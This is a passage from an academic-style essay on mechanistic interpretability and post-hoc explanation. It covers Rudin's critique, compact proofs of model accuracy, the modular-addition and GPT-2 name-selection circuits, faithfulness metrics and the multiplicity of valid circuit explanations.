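Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, also separate mechanistic interpretability from post-hoc explanation, but they draw the line between observing a model and intervening on it. An attention head is a component of a language model that determines how much the model draws on each of the other words in a text. People can display its attention weights as a map between words, and these maps often look sensible. Kadem and Zheng count reading these maps as post-hoc explanation and switching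 heads off as mechanistic interpretability.

There are good reasons to distrust attention maps. In experiments by Jain and Wallace, very different attention patterns produced identical predictions. Michel and colleagues tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important.

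Both activities happen after training and neither needs a second model, so this boundary differs somewhat from the one Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw. Reading the fixed weights that feed into the car neuron also counts as watching, even though it reveals much more about the computation than an attention map does. Kadem and Zheng accept that their categories overlap and that an attention map can be part of a mechanistic analysis.

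### The case for calling it post-hoc

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, recognise only two categories. They put sparse autoencoders, probes and causal interventions under post-hoc analysis, alongside LIME, because all of these apply external tools to a fixed model and rely on approximations instead of the model's own computation.

That is fair to sparse autoencoders but less fair to interventions. Gao and colleagues grant that interventions are more faithful locally. Their remaining objection is that many small causal findings are hard to assemble into an account of the whole model. This problem is serious, but missing detail is a different fault from a surrogate's failure to share the model's computation.

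Gao and colleagues call a method intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the path of the computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output. Taken literally, this test could make InceptionV1's car neuron an intrinsic explanation, because the neuron lies on that path and changing its activation changes what later layers receive. Gao and colleagues could reply that nobody built the network to contain a readable detector. But they would then be classifying explanations by how the model was designed rather than by whether the explanations are faithful.

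Barez and colleagues use "post hoc" in two senses in one survey. When they compare feature extraction with networks designed to be readable, they say researchers apply extraction post hoc. When they list the families of interpretability methods, they put mechanistic methods under a separate heading from "probing and related post-hoc analyses". These uses don't really conflict, since the first is about when the work happens and the second is about how strong the causal evidence is. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) also classifies the field's usual methods as post-hoc.

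### Training a model to suit its explanation

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, think that neither of the established approaches has been fruitful. Models that researchers call inherently interpretable are often only partly interpretable. A neural modular network, for example, answers a question by assembling a short program, which might filter a list and then find the largest number. People can read the program, but each step is itself a neural network, so there is little guarantee that the step called "filter" actually filters the list.

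Madsen and colleagues see a cycle in post-hoc explanation, in which some researchers propose methods and others debunk them. These methods include pictures of what most excites a neuron, which circuit researchers also use. Madsen and colleagues accept that networks probably do represent high-level concepts, but they cite several studies in which such pictures did not usefully explain what particular neurons do.

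They describe three newer approaches, all of which train what would otherwise be a black box so that its explanations are easier to trust:

- Developers can train a model until a particular explanation method becomes faithful to it. An algorithm might delete unnecessary inputs while the model learns to predict from whatever remains. If a second network chooses the inputs, though, it may learn to signal the answer through its choice, for example by keeping the first word whenever the answer is yes.
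- Developers can make faithfulness easy to measure. A common test deletes the words that an explanation ranks as important and checks whether the prediction changes. An ordinary model may react simply because it has never seen sentences with holes in them, and training it on such sentences removes that confusion.
- A model can produce its own explanation along with its answer, as chatbots do. Madsen and colleagues found little evidence that these explanations match the model's reasoning. The people who wrote the examples for training could not see how the model worked either.

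The first of these makes it especially hard to define post-hoc by method, because the same algorithm might give a post-hoc explanation of one model but not of another that developers had trained to suit it. Madsen and colleagues mention mechanistic interpretability only as a way of understanding models, not as one of the new approaches. They advise researchers to adopt a specific, measurable definition of faithfulness and not to assume that a method is faithful because of its category. This advice applies to mechanistic interpretability too.

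### Found in the network or imposed on it

The claim that researchers extract explanations from a network depends on how well they can tell an extracted explanation from an invented one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the claim with an argument from the philosophy of science. Satellite navigation relies on predictions from the theory of relativity, and its success would be a miracle if the theory were nowhere near true, so there is reason to think the theory is approximately true.

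They apply the no-miracles argument twice. First, networks predict new cases remarkably well, which would be a miracle if their internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world, so a successful network contains something to find. Second, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at each layer very well, that too would be a miracle unless the explanation roughly matched what the network contains.

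The first application seems right but limited. A network could succeed through thousands of unrelated rules of thumb, which would be real structure that no person could follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some networks memorise answers or use faulty heuristics. They conjecture, but do not argue, that people can understand what matters in a network, a hope they call "Explanatory Optimism". They also say that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if even the weak form of this conjecture is false.

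The second application depends on how demanding the predictions are. Each layer's activations are outputs of the layers below, so a sceptic could say that matching them is the old standard with more numbers to match. Someone could train a surrogate to do it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore add conditions, adapted from work by Jacqueline Harding, for saying that activations represent something. For the car feature, they would be roughly these:

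- The activations carry information about whether the image contains a car.
- The network uses that information, so removing it makes the network worse at its task.
- The information can mislead the network. Inserting it during a run on a photograph without a car makes the network more likely to respond as if there were one.

Researchers cannot carry out the last two tests with a surrogate fitted to outputs, because it does not show which activations to change. They can also use an explanation to make risky predictions about new inputs. If the car neuron detects windows above wheels, an upside-down car should excite it less.

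Another check is to apply the method where there is nothing to find. Madsen and colleagues report that probes detected linguistic properties equally well when researchers used an untrained network or randomised data. Since an untrained network has not learned any grammar, this is strong evidence that the probes imposed the structure rather than found it. A sparse autoencoder needs the same check, because it is trained to produce sparse features whether or not the network is organised that way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that using one commits researchers to the theory that features are sparse and linear.

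Researchers can also test a method on a network whose mechanism they already know, and Barez and colleagues suggest building benchmarks from such networks. This avoids the problem that a trained network has no original source code to compare with. However, a method that recovers a planted algorithm might still fail on one that a network learned for itself.

Part of any explanation will be imposed by the person giving it, even if the explanation passes every test. The weight between two neurons is a fact about the network, but the label "wheel detector" is a person's summary of the images that activate one of them. Barez and colleagues note that the choice of label and level of detail can be subjective. A complete list of the network's multiplications would avoid these choices and match every activation exactly, but it would be useless as an explanation.

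Few published explanations meet the full standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give one possible example, Nanda and colleagues' account of how a small network does modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face. They say that substituting some other explanations for part of a model's computation noticeably changes its performance. They also admit that the statistical tests in use may be much too weak. Passing them would not be conclusive, since researchers have had to revise even careful accounts of small networks.

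### Which disagreements matter

Much of the dispute over classification is about what to call "post-hoc", which no experiment could settle. Gao and colleagues call causal interventions post-hoc, while Kadem and Zheng call them mechanistic and therefore not post-hoc. But both groups accept that researchers carry out these interventions after training, and that the interventions give better evidence than observation alone.

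Madsen and colleagues, citing Rudin, say the intrinsic camp believes that only models designed to be explained can be explained. This is a claim about what researchers can achieve, so a faithful account of a network that nobody designed to be explained would count against it. The modular arithmetic network is probably a counterexample, and the car neuron may be one on a very small scale. The claim has not been refuted for large models because, as Barez and colleagues say, current methods explain only a fraction of these models' behaviour.

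Rudin's complaint about faithfulness depends on whether a particular sparse autoencoder's features exist in the network it imitates, and whether a circuit that gives the right outputs computes them in the same way as the network. Both are questions of evidence, and when the explanation was produced has no bearing on them. Rudin's complaint about missing detail is harder to answer, since an account of the car neuron could be perfectly faithful and still explain almost nothing about why the network misclassified a particular photograph.

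## Whether a complete explanation would make the network unnecessary

Rudin's claim that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere comes from a dilemma. Either the explanation correctly predicts the black box's output for every input, or it gets the output wrong for at least one.

Rudin argues that if an explanation sometimes differs from the black box, users often can't tell where, so they can't trust the explanation in any particular case and have no reason to trust the black box either. An explanation that always matched the black box could replace it, which for Rudin means that the original model was interpretable.

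A full account of a network's computation might replace the network, which a heat map could not do. The dilemma is therefore a threat to mechanistic interpretability even if the field succeeds.

### Incomplete statements and bounded errors

An explanation can be incomplete without being false. For example, it is exactly true that Rudin's three rules for predicting rearrest never predict an arrest for a woman with no prior offences, even though this doesn't describe how they treat men. Rudin could reply that only a separate model counts as an explanation, but then the claim that explanations must be wrong would apply only to such surrogate models, not to a true statement about one circuit.

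An explanation can also have a known maximum error. Suppose a bank's network scores applicants from 0 to 1 and approves those above 0.5, and a simple formula is proven to always come within 0.05 of the network's score. If the formula gives an applicant 0.62, the network's score is at least 0.57, so the network approves the loan. The formula is unreliable only for applicants it scores between 0.45 and 0.55, and the bank can identify them in advance. If the bank knew only that the formula agreed with the network on 90% of past applicants, it couldn't tell which new applicants the formula might get wrong. But the proven bound covers only outputs, so the formula might still use different variables from the network.

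Researchers can also prove some guarantees about circuits. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used neural network verification software to find circuits in image models. Their guarantees cover continuous ranges of inputs, which testing individual images cannot do.

### Proofs that rely on an explanation

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove how accurate a network is. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer had one layer and one attention head. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

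The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so a 21 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a 20 and about 41 times as much as an 18.

Anyone can prove a network's accuracy by running it on every input, without understanding how it works. Gross and colleagues used what they knew about the attention head to avoid most of this work. Attention averages the contributions of the numbers, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't distort the network's output more than the worst of them could alone. To certify the input 7, 12, 30, 25, they only need to check inputs made from 30, 25 and 7, and others made from 30, 25 and 12. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of its fourth power.

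Even shorter proofs group together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them. They also use the fact that some components of the network hardly vary with certain inputs.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
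| Also group the smaller numbers and use the components that hardly vary | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, ignoring which components hardly vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two proofs take about the same amount of computation, but knowing one more fact about the network doubles the guarantee. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of equal length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

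This method partly answers Rudin's worry about errors in unknown places. The proofs assume that whatever the explanation omits behaves as badly as possible, and they count an input as correct only after certifying it. A gap in the explanation therefore weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it false. In principle, somebody could list every uncertified input.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general test of mechanistic explanations. A better explanation should allow a tighter guarantee with the same effort, or the same guarantee with less effort. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to networks that learn the operations of mathematical groups, such as combining two rearrangements of a list. A more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee without a longer proof.

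Assuming that everything unexplained behaves as badly as possible greatly weakens guarantees about larger networks. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the transformer's matrices separately, each simplification introduced a small error. The worst possible combination of those errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for arguments about typical behaviour, which would give up the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

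Gross and colleagues also had to write their proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. The method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers of a small story-writing model, but not for the whole model.

### Explanations as idealisations

Another reply to Rudin comes from Fleisher (2022), who accepts in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that explanations are partly false but denies that this makes them useless. Fleisher compares methods such as LIME to idealised scientific models, which deliberately misrepresent what they describe. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas is like that, but the law correctly predicts that heating a sealed container from 300 to 330 kelvin raises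 the pressure by about 10%. On this view, a surrogate can help people understand a black box even if it computes something quite different.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin similarly, pointing out that science has not traditionally required strict truth. But Sullivan also wants to distinguish acceptable idealisations from deceptive explanations, and the comparison with physics suggests where the line might fall. Physicists ignore the size of molecules because it barely affects pressure under ordinary conditions, and they know roughly when it starts to matter. However, a lawyer who wants to know whether race affected a defendant's score would be misled by a surrogate that uses race in place of criminal history.

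Philosophers also disagree about why idealised models work. Some think that only the true parts of a model provide understanding and that the false parts merely make it convenient. If so, anyone using a surrogate still needs to know which parts of it are true of the black box, and the surrogate's outputs may not reveal that.

### Adding numbers on a circle

The remaining possibility is that an explanation is complete. The best-known candidate is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* by Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), which explains how a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113 does the addition. In arithmetic modulo 113, the count returns to 0 after 112.

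The expression (a + b) mod 113 gives the right answer for all 12,769 pairs of inputs, so it could perfectly replace this network, and it was available before the network was trained. But it doesn't show how the network's 200,000 or so weights produce the answer. An explanation can therefore match every output, and make the network unnecessary, while the network remains a black box. Rudin's conclusion that the original model was interpretable follows only if the explanation also matches the network's computation.

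Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds by rotating around a circle. The method is easier to follow modulo 7, where 5 + 4 = 2:

1. The network gives each number an angle. One step is a seventh of a full turn, or about 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines these using the identity cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and a similar one for the sine. This gives the sine and cosine of the total, 462.9°, which is the same direction as 102.9°.
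3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between the total and that answer's own angle. The angle for 2 is 102.9°, so the difference is zero and the cosine has its maximum value, 1.

The answers 1 and 3 also score fairly well, at 0.62. Modulo 113 this would be a serious problem, because neighbouring answers are only 3.2° apart and would score 0.998. The network solves it by doing the calculation at several frequencies and adding up the scores. At frequency 2, every angle doubles:

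| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The correct answer now leads by 1.60 instead of 0.38. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

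They tested this account by interfering with the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output scores made it perform much worse. Removing everything else cut its loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce, by 70%. They also replaced the output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, which accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores and reduced the loss by about four-fifths.

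This is strong evidence that the algorithm is right, but an exact copy would have had the same loss as the network. The formula omits some leftover activity that slightly harms the network's performance.

Nanda and colleagues' account was also incomplete, because it described what enters and leaves the layer of neurons but not how the neurons combine the angles. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues filled a similar gap for a closely related network. Each neuron in that network contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate the whole area, which equals the value the network needs. Yip and colleagues used this explanation to bound the layer's error without running the layer on every pair of inputs.

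An explanation of one network may not apply to another. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that different training settings can produce different mechanisms for the same task.

How readable a network looks can also depend on how researchers describe it. Networks that multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, which suggested a much messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this appearance to researchers' use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. The network multiplies numbers by adding their exponents, and its frequencies are sparse and readable when researchers use a tool suited to multiplication.

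By Rudin's definition, that network was a black box until somebody found a readable description of it. The description had always existed, but nobody could follow the network without it.

### Programs extracted from networks

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, went further and automatically converted networks into short Python programs. Their method, MIPS, looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. It then simplifies the network's weights without changing its outputs, and checks whether its internal states form clusters that could stand for bits or whole numbers. If they do, MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that connect one state to the next.

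In a network that adds binary numbers, the states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The resulting program was the standard method of adding column by column. Michaud and colleagues then used verification software to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones they had never tested. This proof is a much stronger assurance than the original network's perfect test score.

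MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 language model that saw only example inputs and outputs, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Today's language models would presumably do better, so this is weak evidence that looking inside a network reveals programs that its behaviour does not.

The 30 failures are informative because Michaud and colleagues had already discarded every task that a network couldn't learn perfectly. In some cases, noise in the internal states put a few wrong entries into a table whose pattern a person could still recognise. In others, such as finding the most common digit so far, the network stored continuous quantities that MIPS couldn't turn into bits or integers. The tasks were also easy for programmers to code, unlike recognising a husky.

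One pair of programs shows how much the description matters. Both came from a network that adds up the last five numbers in a list. In the version extracted after simplification, five variables hold the last five numbers, and the program adds them. In the other, the variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and one of the update rules is

new d = −b + e − x + 472

where x is the latest number. The program then outputs 483 − d. Given 4 and then 7, both programs output 4 and then 11. Hardly anyone could tell from the second program what it does, although it is nearly as short as the first.

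Rudin is therefore right that a complete explanation could make the network unnecessary. A hospital with a program like the readable one should use it instead of the network. But this would be a success for reverse engineering, because researchers would have found the program by studying the network. Rudin accepts black boxes as tools for discovery, for instance to establish how accurate a model could be. The remaining disagreement is whether to search for an interpretable model directly or to train a network and extract one from it.

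### Whether large models have short explanations

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that anyone will extract a complete explanation from a large model. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas an explanation a person could hold in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model, a vastly smaller model could probably have done the same work. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, researchers would have solved that problem long ago.

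This is close to Rudin's dilemma, but Rudin thinks a simple replacement often exists and that people should look for it, while Hendrycks and Hiscott think the complexity is there because the task needs it. Rudin may be right about rearrest data, and Hendrycks and Hiscott may be right about language models.

A network's file size is a poor measure of how complicated its computation is. The modular addition network has over 200,000 weights, but its algorithm fits on a page. But a language model also has to store an enormous number of facts, and there is no short way to write down facts that are mostly unrelated. Requiring an explanation to fit in a paragraph also seems too strict, because programmers understand large programs one part at a time, without holding the whole in mind.

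Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about rare cases is harder to answer. They argue that people shorten an explanation by keeping the main patterns and dropping the exceptions, and that the exceptions are often the dangerous cases. An explanation that covers 99.9% of a hospital's patients misses one in a thousand, and those patients might be the ones with unusual diseases.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) accept losing detail to gain insight, since a map as large as the world would be useless. That trade-off is reasonable for a general theory of how networks learn, but less reassuring to someone who has to decide about a single patient.

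Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful. The strong form of their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity. The weak form is that people can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow people plenty of time, memory aids and other tools, so a long explanation would still count. The principle would fail if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which affect the computation but which nobody could translate into human terms.

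The principle is still too vague to prove or refute, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave others to define the class of complexity and decide how to measure "most". They seem to overstate what partial success requires when they say that mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form. Researchers could understand the car neuron even if most of InceptionV1 were incomprehensible to them. But the weak form may not be enough for high-stakes decisions, because people could understand most of a model's important behaviour and still miss a dangerous exception.

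### Interpretation as compression

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose treating interpretation as a form of compression that preserves behaviour. They separate a model's structure (its parts and their connections) from what the parts compute. In "compressive refinement", researchers rearrange the model into simpler parts while keeping its overall function the same or within a set tolerance of the original.

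Suppose a network names an animal and its colour, and a single component handles all 200 combinations of 20 animals and 10 colours. If researchers can separate it into one part for animals and another for colours, they have only 30 cases to describe. The separation doesn't change the outputs, but it lets researchers see the component's structure.

A shorter description isn't always easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this point with a zip file, which is smaller than the original file but not obviously more enlightening. Gauderis and colleagues therefore count two costs: L_rep, the length of the description of the model's parts and wiring, and L_int, the length of the explanation needed to connect those parts to human concepts. A refinement is worthwhile when

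L_rep(old) − L_rep(new) ≥ L_int(new) − L_int(old)

If a revision shortens the description by 400 bits and makes the parts 300 bits harder to explain, the total improves. If the parts become 500 bits harder to explain, the researchers should keep the old version. A computer could minimise the length of the description, but how hard the parts are to explain depends on the reader, and nobody has a general way to measure that difficulty.

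Gauderis and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures they expect people to find readable, such as sparse ones. If shorter descriptions do correspond to more readable structures, every successful compression makes the model easier to explain. Developers can also train networks to be sparse from the start.

The proposal is so far a mathematical framework, without a demonstration on a large model. It is attractive because it doesn't assume Explanatory Optimism. Gauderis and colleagues say that if no compression succeeds under a suitable code, the model's parts have no simpler interpretation. Showing that no compression exists would be a discovery about the model, but researchers who fail to find one may be using the wrong description, as they were with modular multiplication.

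## What full access to the weights adds

The main answer to Rudin's complaint about faithfulness is that researchers who have a network's weights can test claims about how it works instead of guessing from its outputs. They can follow the calculation, change one part of it and run it again.

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, use this argument against LIME and SHAP, a popular method that divides the credit for a prediction among the input variables. They describe both methods as correlational, whereas interventions inside a network test causes and can prove a hypothesis wrong. They cite a model that based its decisions on a sensitive attribute, such as race, but its makers had rigged it so that SHAP credited a less sensitive one, such as age.

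### A model that ignores a variable

Suppose a model receives three facts about each person, all coded as 0 or 1. The first, x₁, is whether they have prior offences, x₂ is whether they are young, and g is which of two groups they belong to. Half of the people have priors, half are young regardless of the other two facts, and g equals x₁ for 90% of people. The model flags a person when

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1

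Someone without the weights fits a surrogate that uses g in place of x₁, so it flags a person when g + x₂ ≥ 1. Both models flag everyone who is young, which is half the people. For the other half, they agree when g equals x₁, which is 90% of the time. The surrogate matches 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 95% of the decisions. That is better than the 80% match of the earlier surrogate based on race, but this one also uses the wrong variable.

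The weights are 1 for x₁, 1 for x₂ and 0 for g, so g can't affect any decision, including decisions about kinds of people who never appeared in the data.

This is easy because there is only one step to read. The same function can also be built from two hidden units:

h₁ = x₁ + g

h₂ = g

output = h₁ − h₂ + x₂

The two copies of g cancel, so the output is still x₁ + x₂. If a researcher ablates h₂ by setting it to 0, the output becomes x₁ + g + x₂. If they fix it at its average value instead, the output becomes x₁ + g + x₂ − 0.5. The table shows whom each version flags.

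| x₁ | x₂ | g | Share of people | Model | Surrogate | h₂ set to 0 | h₂ set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.5% | No | No | No | No |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.5% | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 22.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.5% | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 22.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
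| 1 | 1 | 1 | 22.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The model doesn't discriminate between groups, but a researcher who ablates h₂ might well conclude that it does. Setting h₂ to 0 changes 2.5% of decisions, and fixing it at its average changes 25%. In both cases the people affected all belong to one group. The ablation correctly shows that h₂ matters to the calculation, but h₂ removes g, so switching it off lets g affect the decisions.

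The researcher could avoid this mistake by adding up the two routes from g to the output, which contribute +1 and −1. That works here because every step is addition. In a real network, many neurons output zero when their total input is negative, so two routes can cancel for some inputs and not for others. There are also far too many routes to add up by hand.

The claim that "the model doesn't use g" is also a little unclear for the second network. No decision depends on g, which is what a defendant would want to know. But anyone describing the computation faithfully would have to mention that g goes in and is then subtracted, and an engineer deleting h₂ to save memory would need to know this.

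### What queries can settle

The model has only three binary inputs, so an outsider could query all eight combinations without access to the weights. The queries would show that changing g alone never changes the decision, and that the surrogate is wrong in two rows. Changing one input while holding the others fixed is an experiment, so black-box methods aren't limited to finding correlations, although the contrast drawn by Sengupta and colleagues might suggest they are. But the queries couldn't distinguish the two versions of the network, because both versions give the same outputs.

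Querying every possible input becomes impossible very quickly as a form gets longer. A form with 130 yes-or-no questions has 2¹³⁰ possible sets of answers, more than 10³⁹. An auditor can still learn a lot from a sample. If changing g made no difference for 3,000 people chosen at random from a population, the auditor could be about 95% confident that g matters for no more than 0.1% of that population. But the sample could miss a special rule for some rare combination of answers.

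Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the same point in general terms in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A finite number of queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions they can't prove there are none. Somebody reading the weights could in principle find the special rule without guessing the combination that triggers it. How often that happens depends on how well people can read weights.

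### How GPT-2 small picks a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues made an early and much-studied attempt to do this in a language model in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They examined GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads and was tiny even by the standards of the time. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model tends to continue with "Mary". On 100,000 sentences of this kind, it gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. Its score for the right name was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to making "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

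They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces only what one component sends directly to another. They took the replacement activations from similar sentences with three unrelated names and looked for heads where the swap shrank the lead. After finding the heads that acted on the output, they looked for the heads that acted on those, and so on back towards the input.

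The resulting circuit has 26 heads, and most of its work amounts to three steps:

1. Some heads detect that a name, here John, has appeared before.
2. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence and turn the last group of heads away from John.
3. The last group, the "name movers", attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Separate evidence supported each step. For example, when Wang and colleagues passed a name through the weights of a name mover head, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

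They then tested the circuit as a whole. When they fixed every head outside it at an average value, the circuit kept 87% of the lead. Each head in the circuit made some difference, although a few changed the lead by only about 1%.

The circuit did worse on a test of completeness. If it contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from both the circuit and the model should affect them similarly. This held for randomly chosen sets of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the sets that produced the largest gap between the circuit and the model, they found gaps as large as 3.09, nearly the whole original lead.

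One complication was redundancy. When the researchers switched off all the name movers at once, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Kadem and Zheng note that standard tests of importance assume that removing a component has the same effect whatever else is present. If two heads do the same job, removing either one seems harmless, so a researcher who tested them one at a time could conclude that neither matters.

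The most persuasive evidence for the circuit is probably a successful prediction. If the model works by avoiding whichever name is repeated, repeating both names should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit. Even so, the explanation passed a test it could easily have failed, which a heat map that merely looks sensible has not done.

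Much remained unexplained. The researchers focused on the attention heads and left the layers of neurons between them for later work, even though the model couldn't do the task when every one of those layers except the first was switched off.

### A score that depends on the test

The 87% figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, recalculated it using other reasonable methods. A researcher can replace activations with an average or with values from another sentence, remove whole heads or only particular connections, and do this at every word or only at certain positions. Across these choices, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means that the circuit on its own assigns a higher probability to the wrong name than to the right one, and a score above 100% means that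 it favors the right name by a wider margin than the full model does.

The version that best represented Wang and colleagues' own hypothesis removed connections at specified positions, and its median was well above 100%. Part of the circuit's apparent success must therefore come from leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely.

The score even depends on the order of the arithmetic. Suppose the full model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 89%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Scores for individual sentences also varied widely, so a circuit that matches the model on average may describe many single cases badly, which is a serious limitation when someone needs an explanation of one decision, such as a bail ruling.

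These differences arise partly because each kind of ablation removes something slightly different. Setting a head's output to zero also removes what the head does on every sentence, such as signalling that a name should come next. Replacing the output with its average keeps that signal and removes only the information about which name. A researcher has to decide whether predicting that a name comes next is part of the task.

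Miller and colleagues confirmed this on two tiny transformers that programmers had compiled from known code. Three automatic methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. But that circuit assumed ablation to zero, while the methods replaced activations with values from other inputs, or approximated doing so. When Miller and colleagues judged the methods by the matching standard and applied them all to connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They wrote that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology."

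This is a reasonable defence of the methods, but it makes a faithfulness score on its own nearly useless to an outsider. A court told that "the explanation is 87% faithful" would have to ask how the expert had switched off the rest of the model, and would probably not understand the answer.

### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether the field's own tests would single out one explanation of a network. They used networks small enough that they could list all or nearly all the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

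They first looked for circuits and then interpreted them. Of all the possible circuits in this network, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each of these, they listed every way of reading its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the activations, and found about 536 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

For example, suppose a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. If the researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "true", the neuron is an OR gate, but with a cut-off of 1.5 it is an AND gate. The activations fit both readings, and the choice between them affects how the researcher reads the next layer.

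Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and searched for it in the network. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a". A match counted as perfect only if swapping a value in the algorithm always had the same effect on its answer as swapping the corresponding activations had on the network's output. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

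That result counts against the claim that intervention sets mechanistic interpretability apart. Both algorithms passed a strict causal test in the same network, but the network can't be using both.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

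One possible reply is that some of these circuits may be duplicates. If a network contains two separate routes to the same answer, both are real, and the completeness test used by Wang and colleagues would require an explanation to include both. Duplication could help explain the number of circuits, but not the incompatible algorithms.

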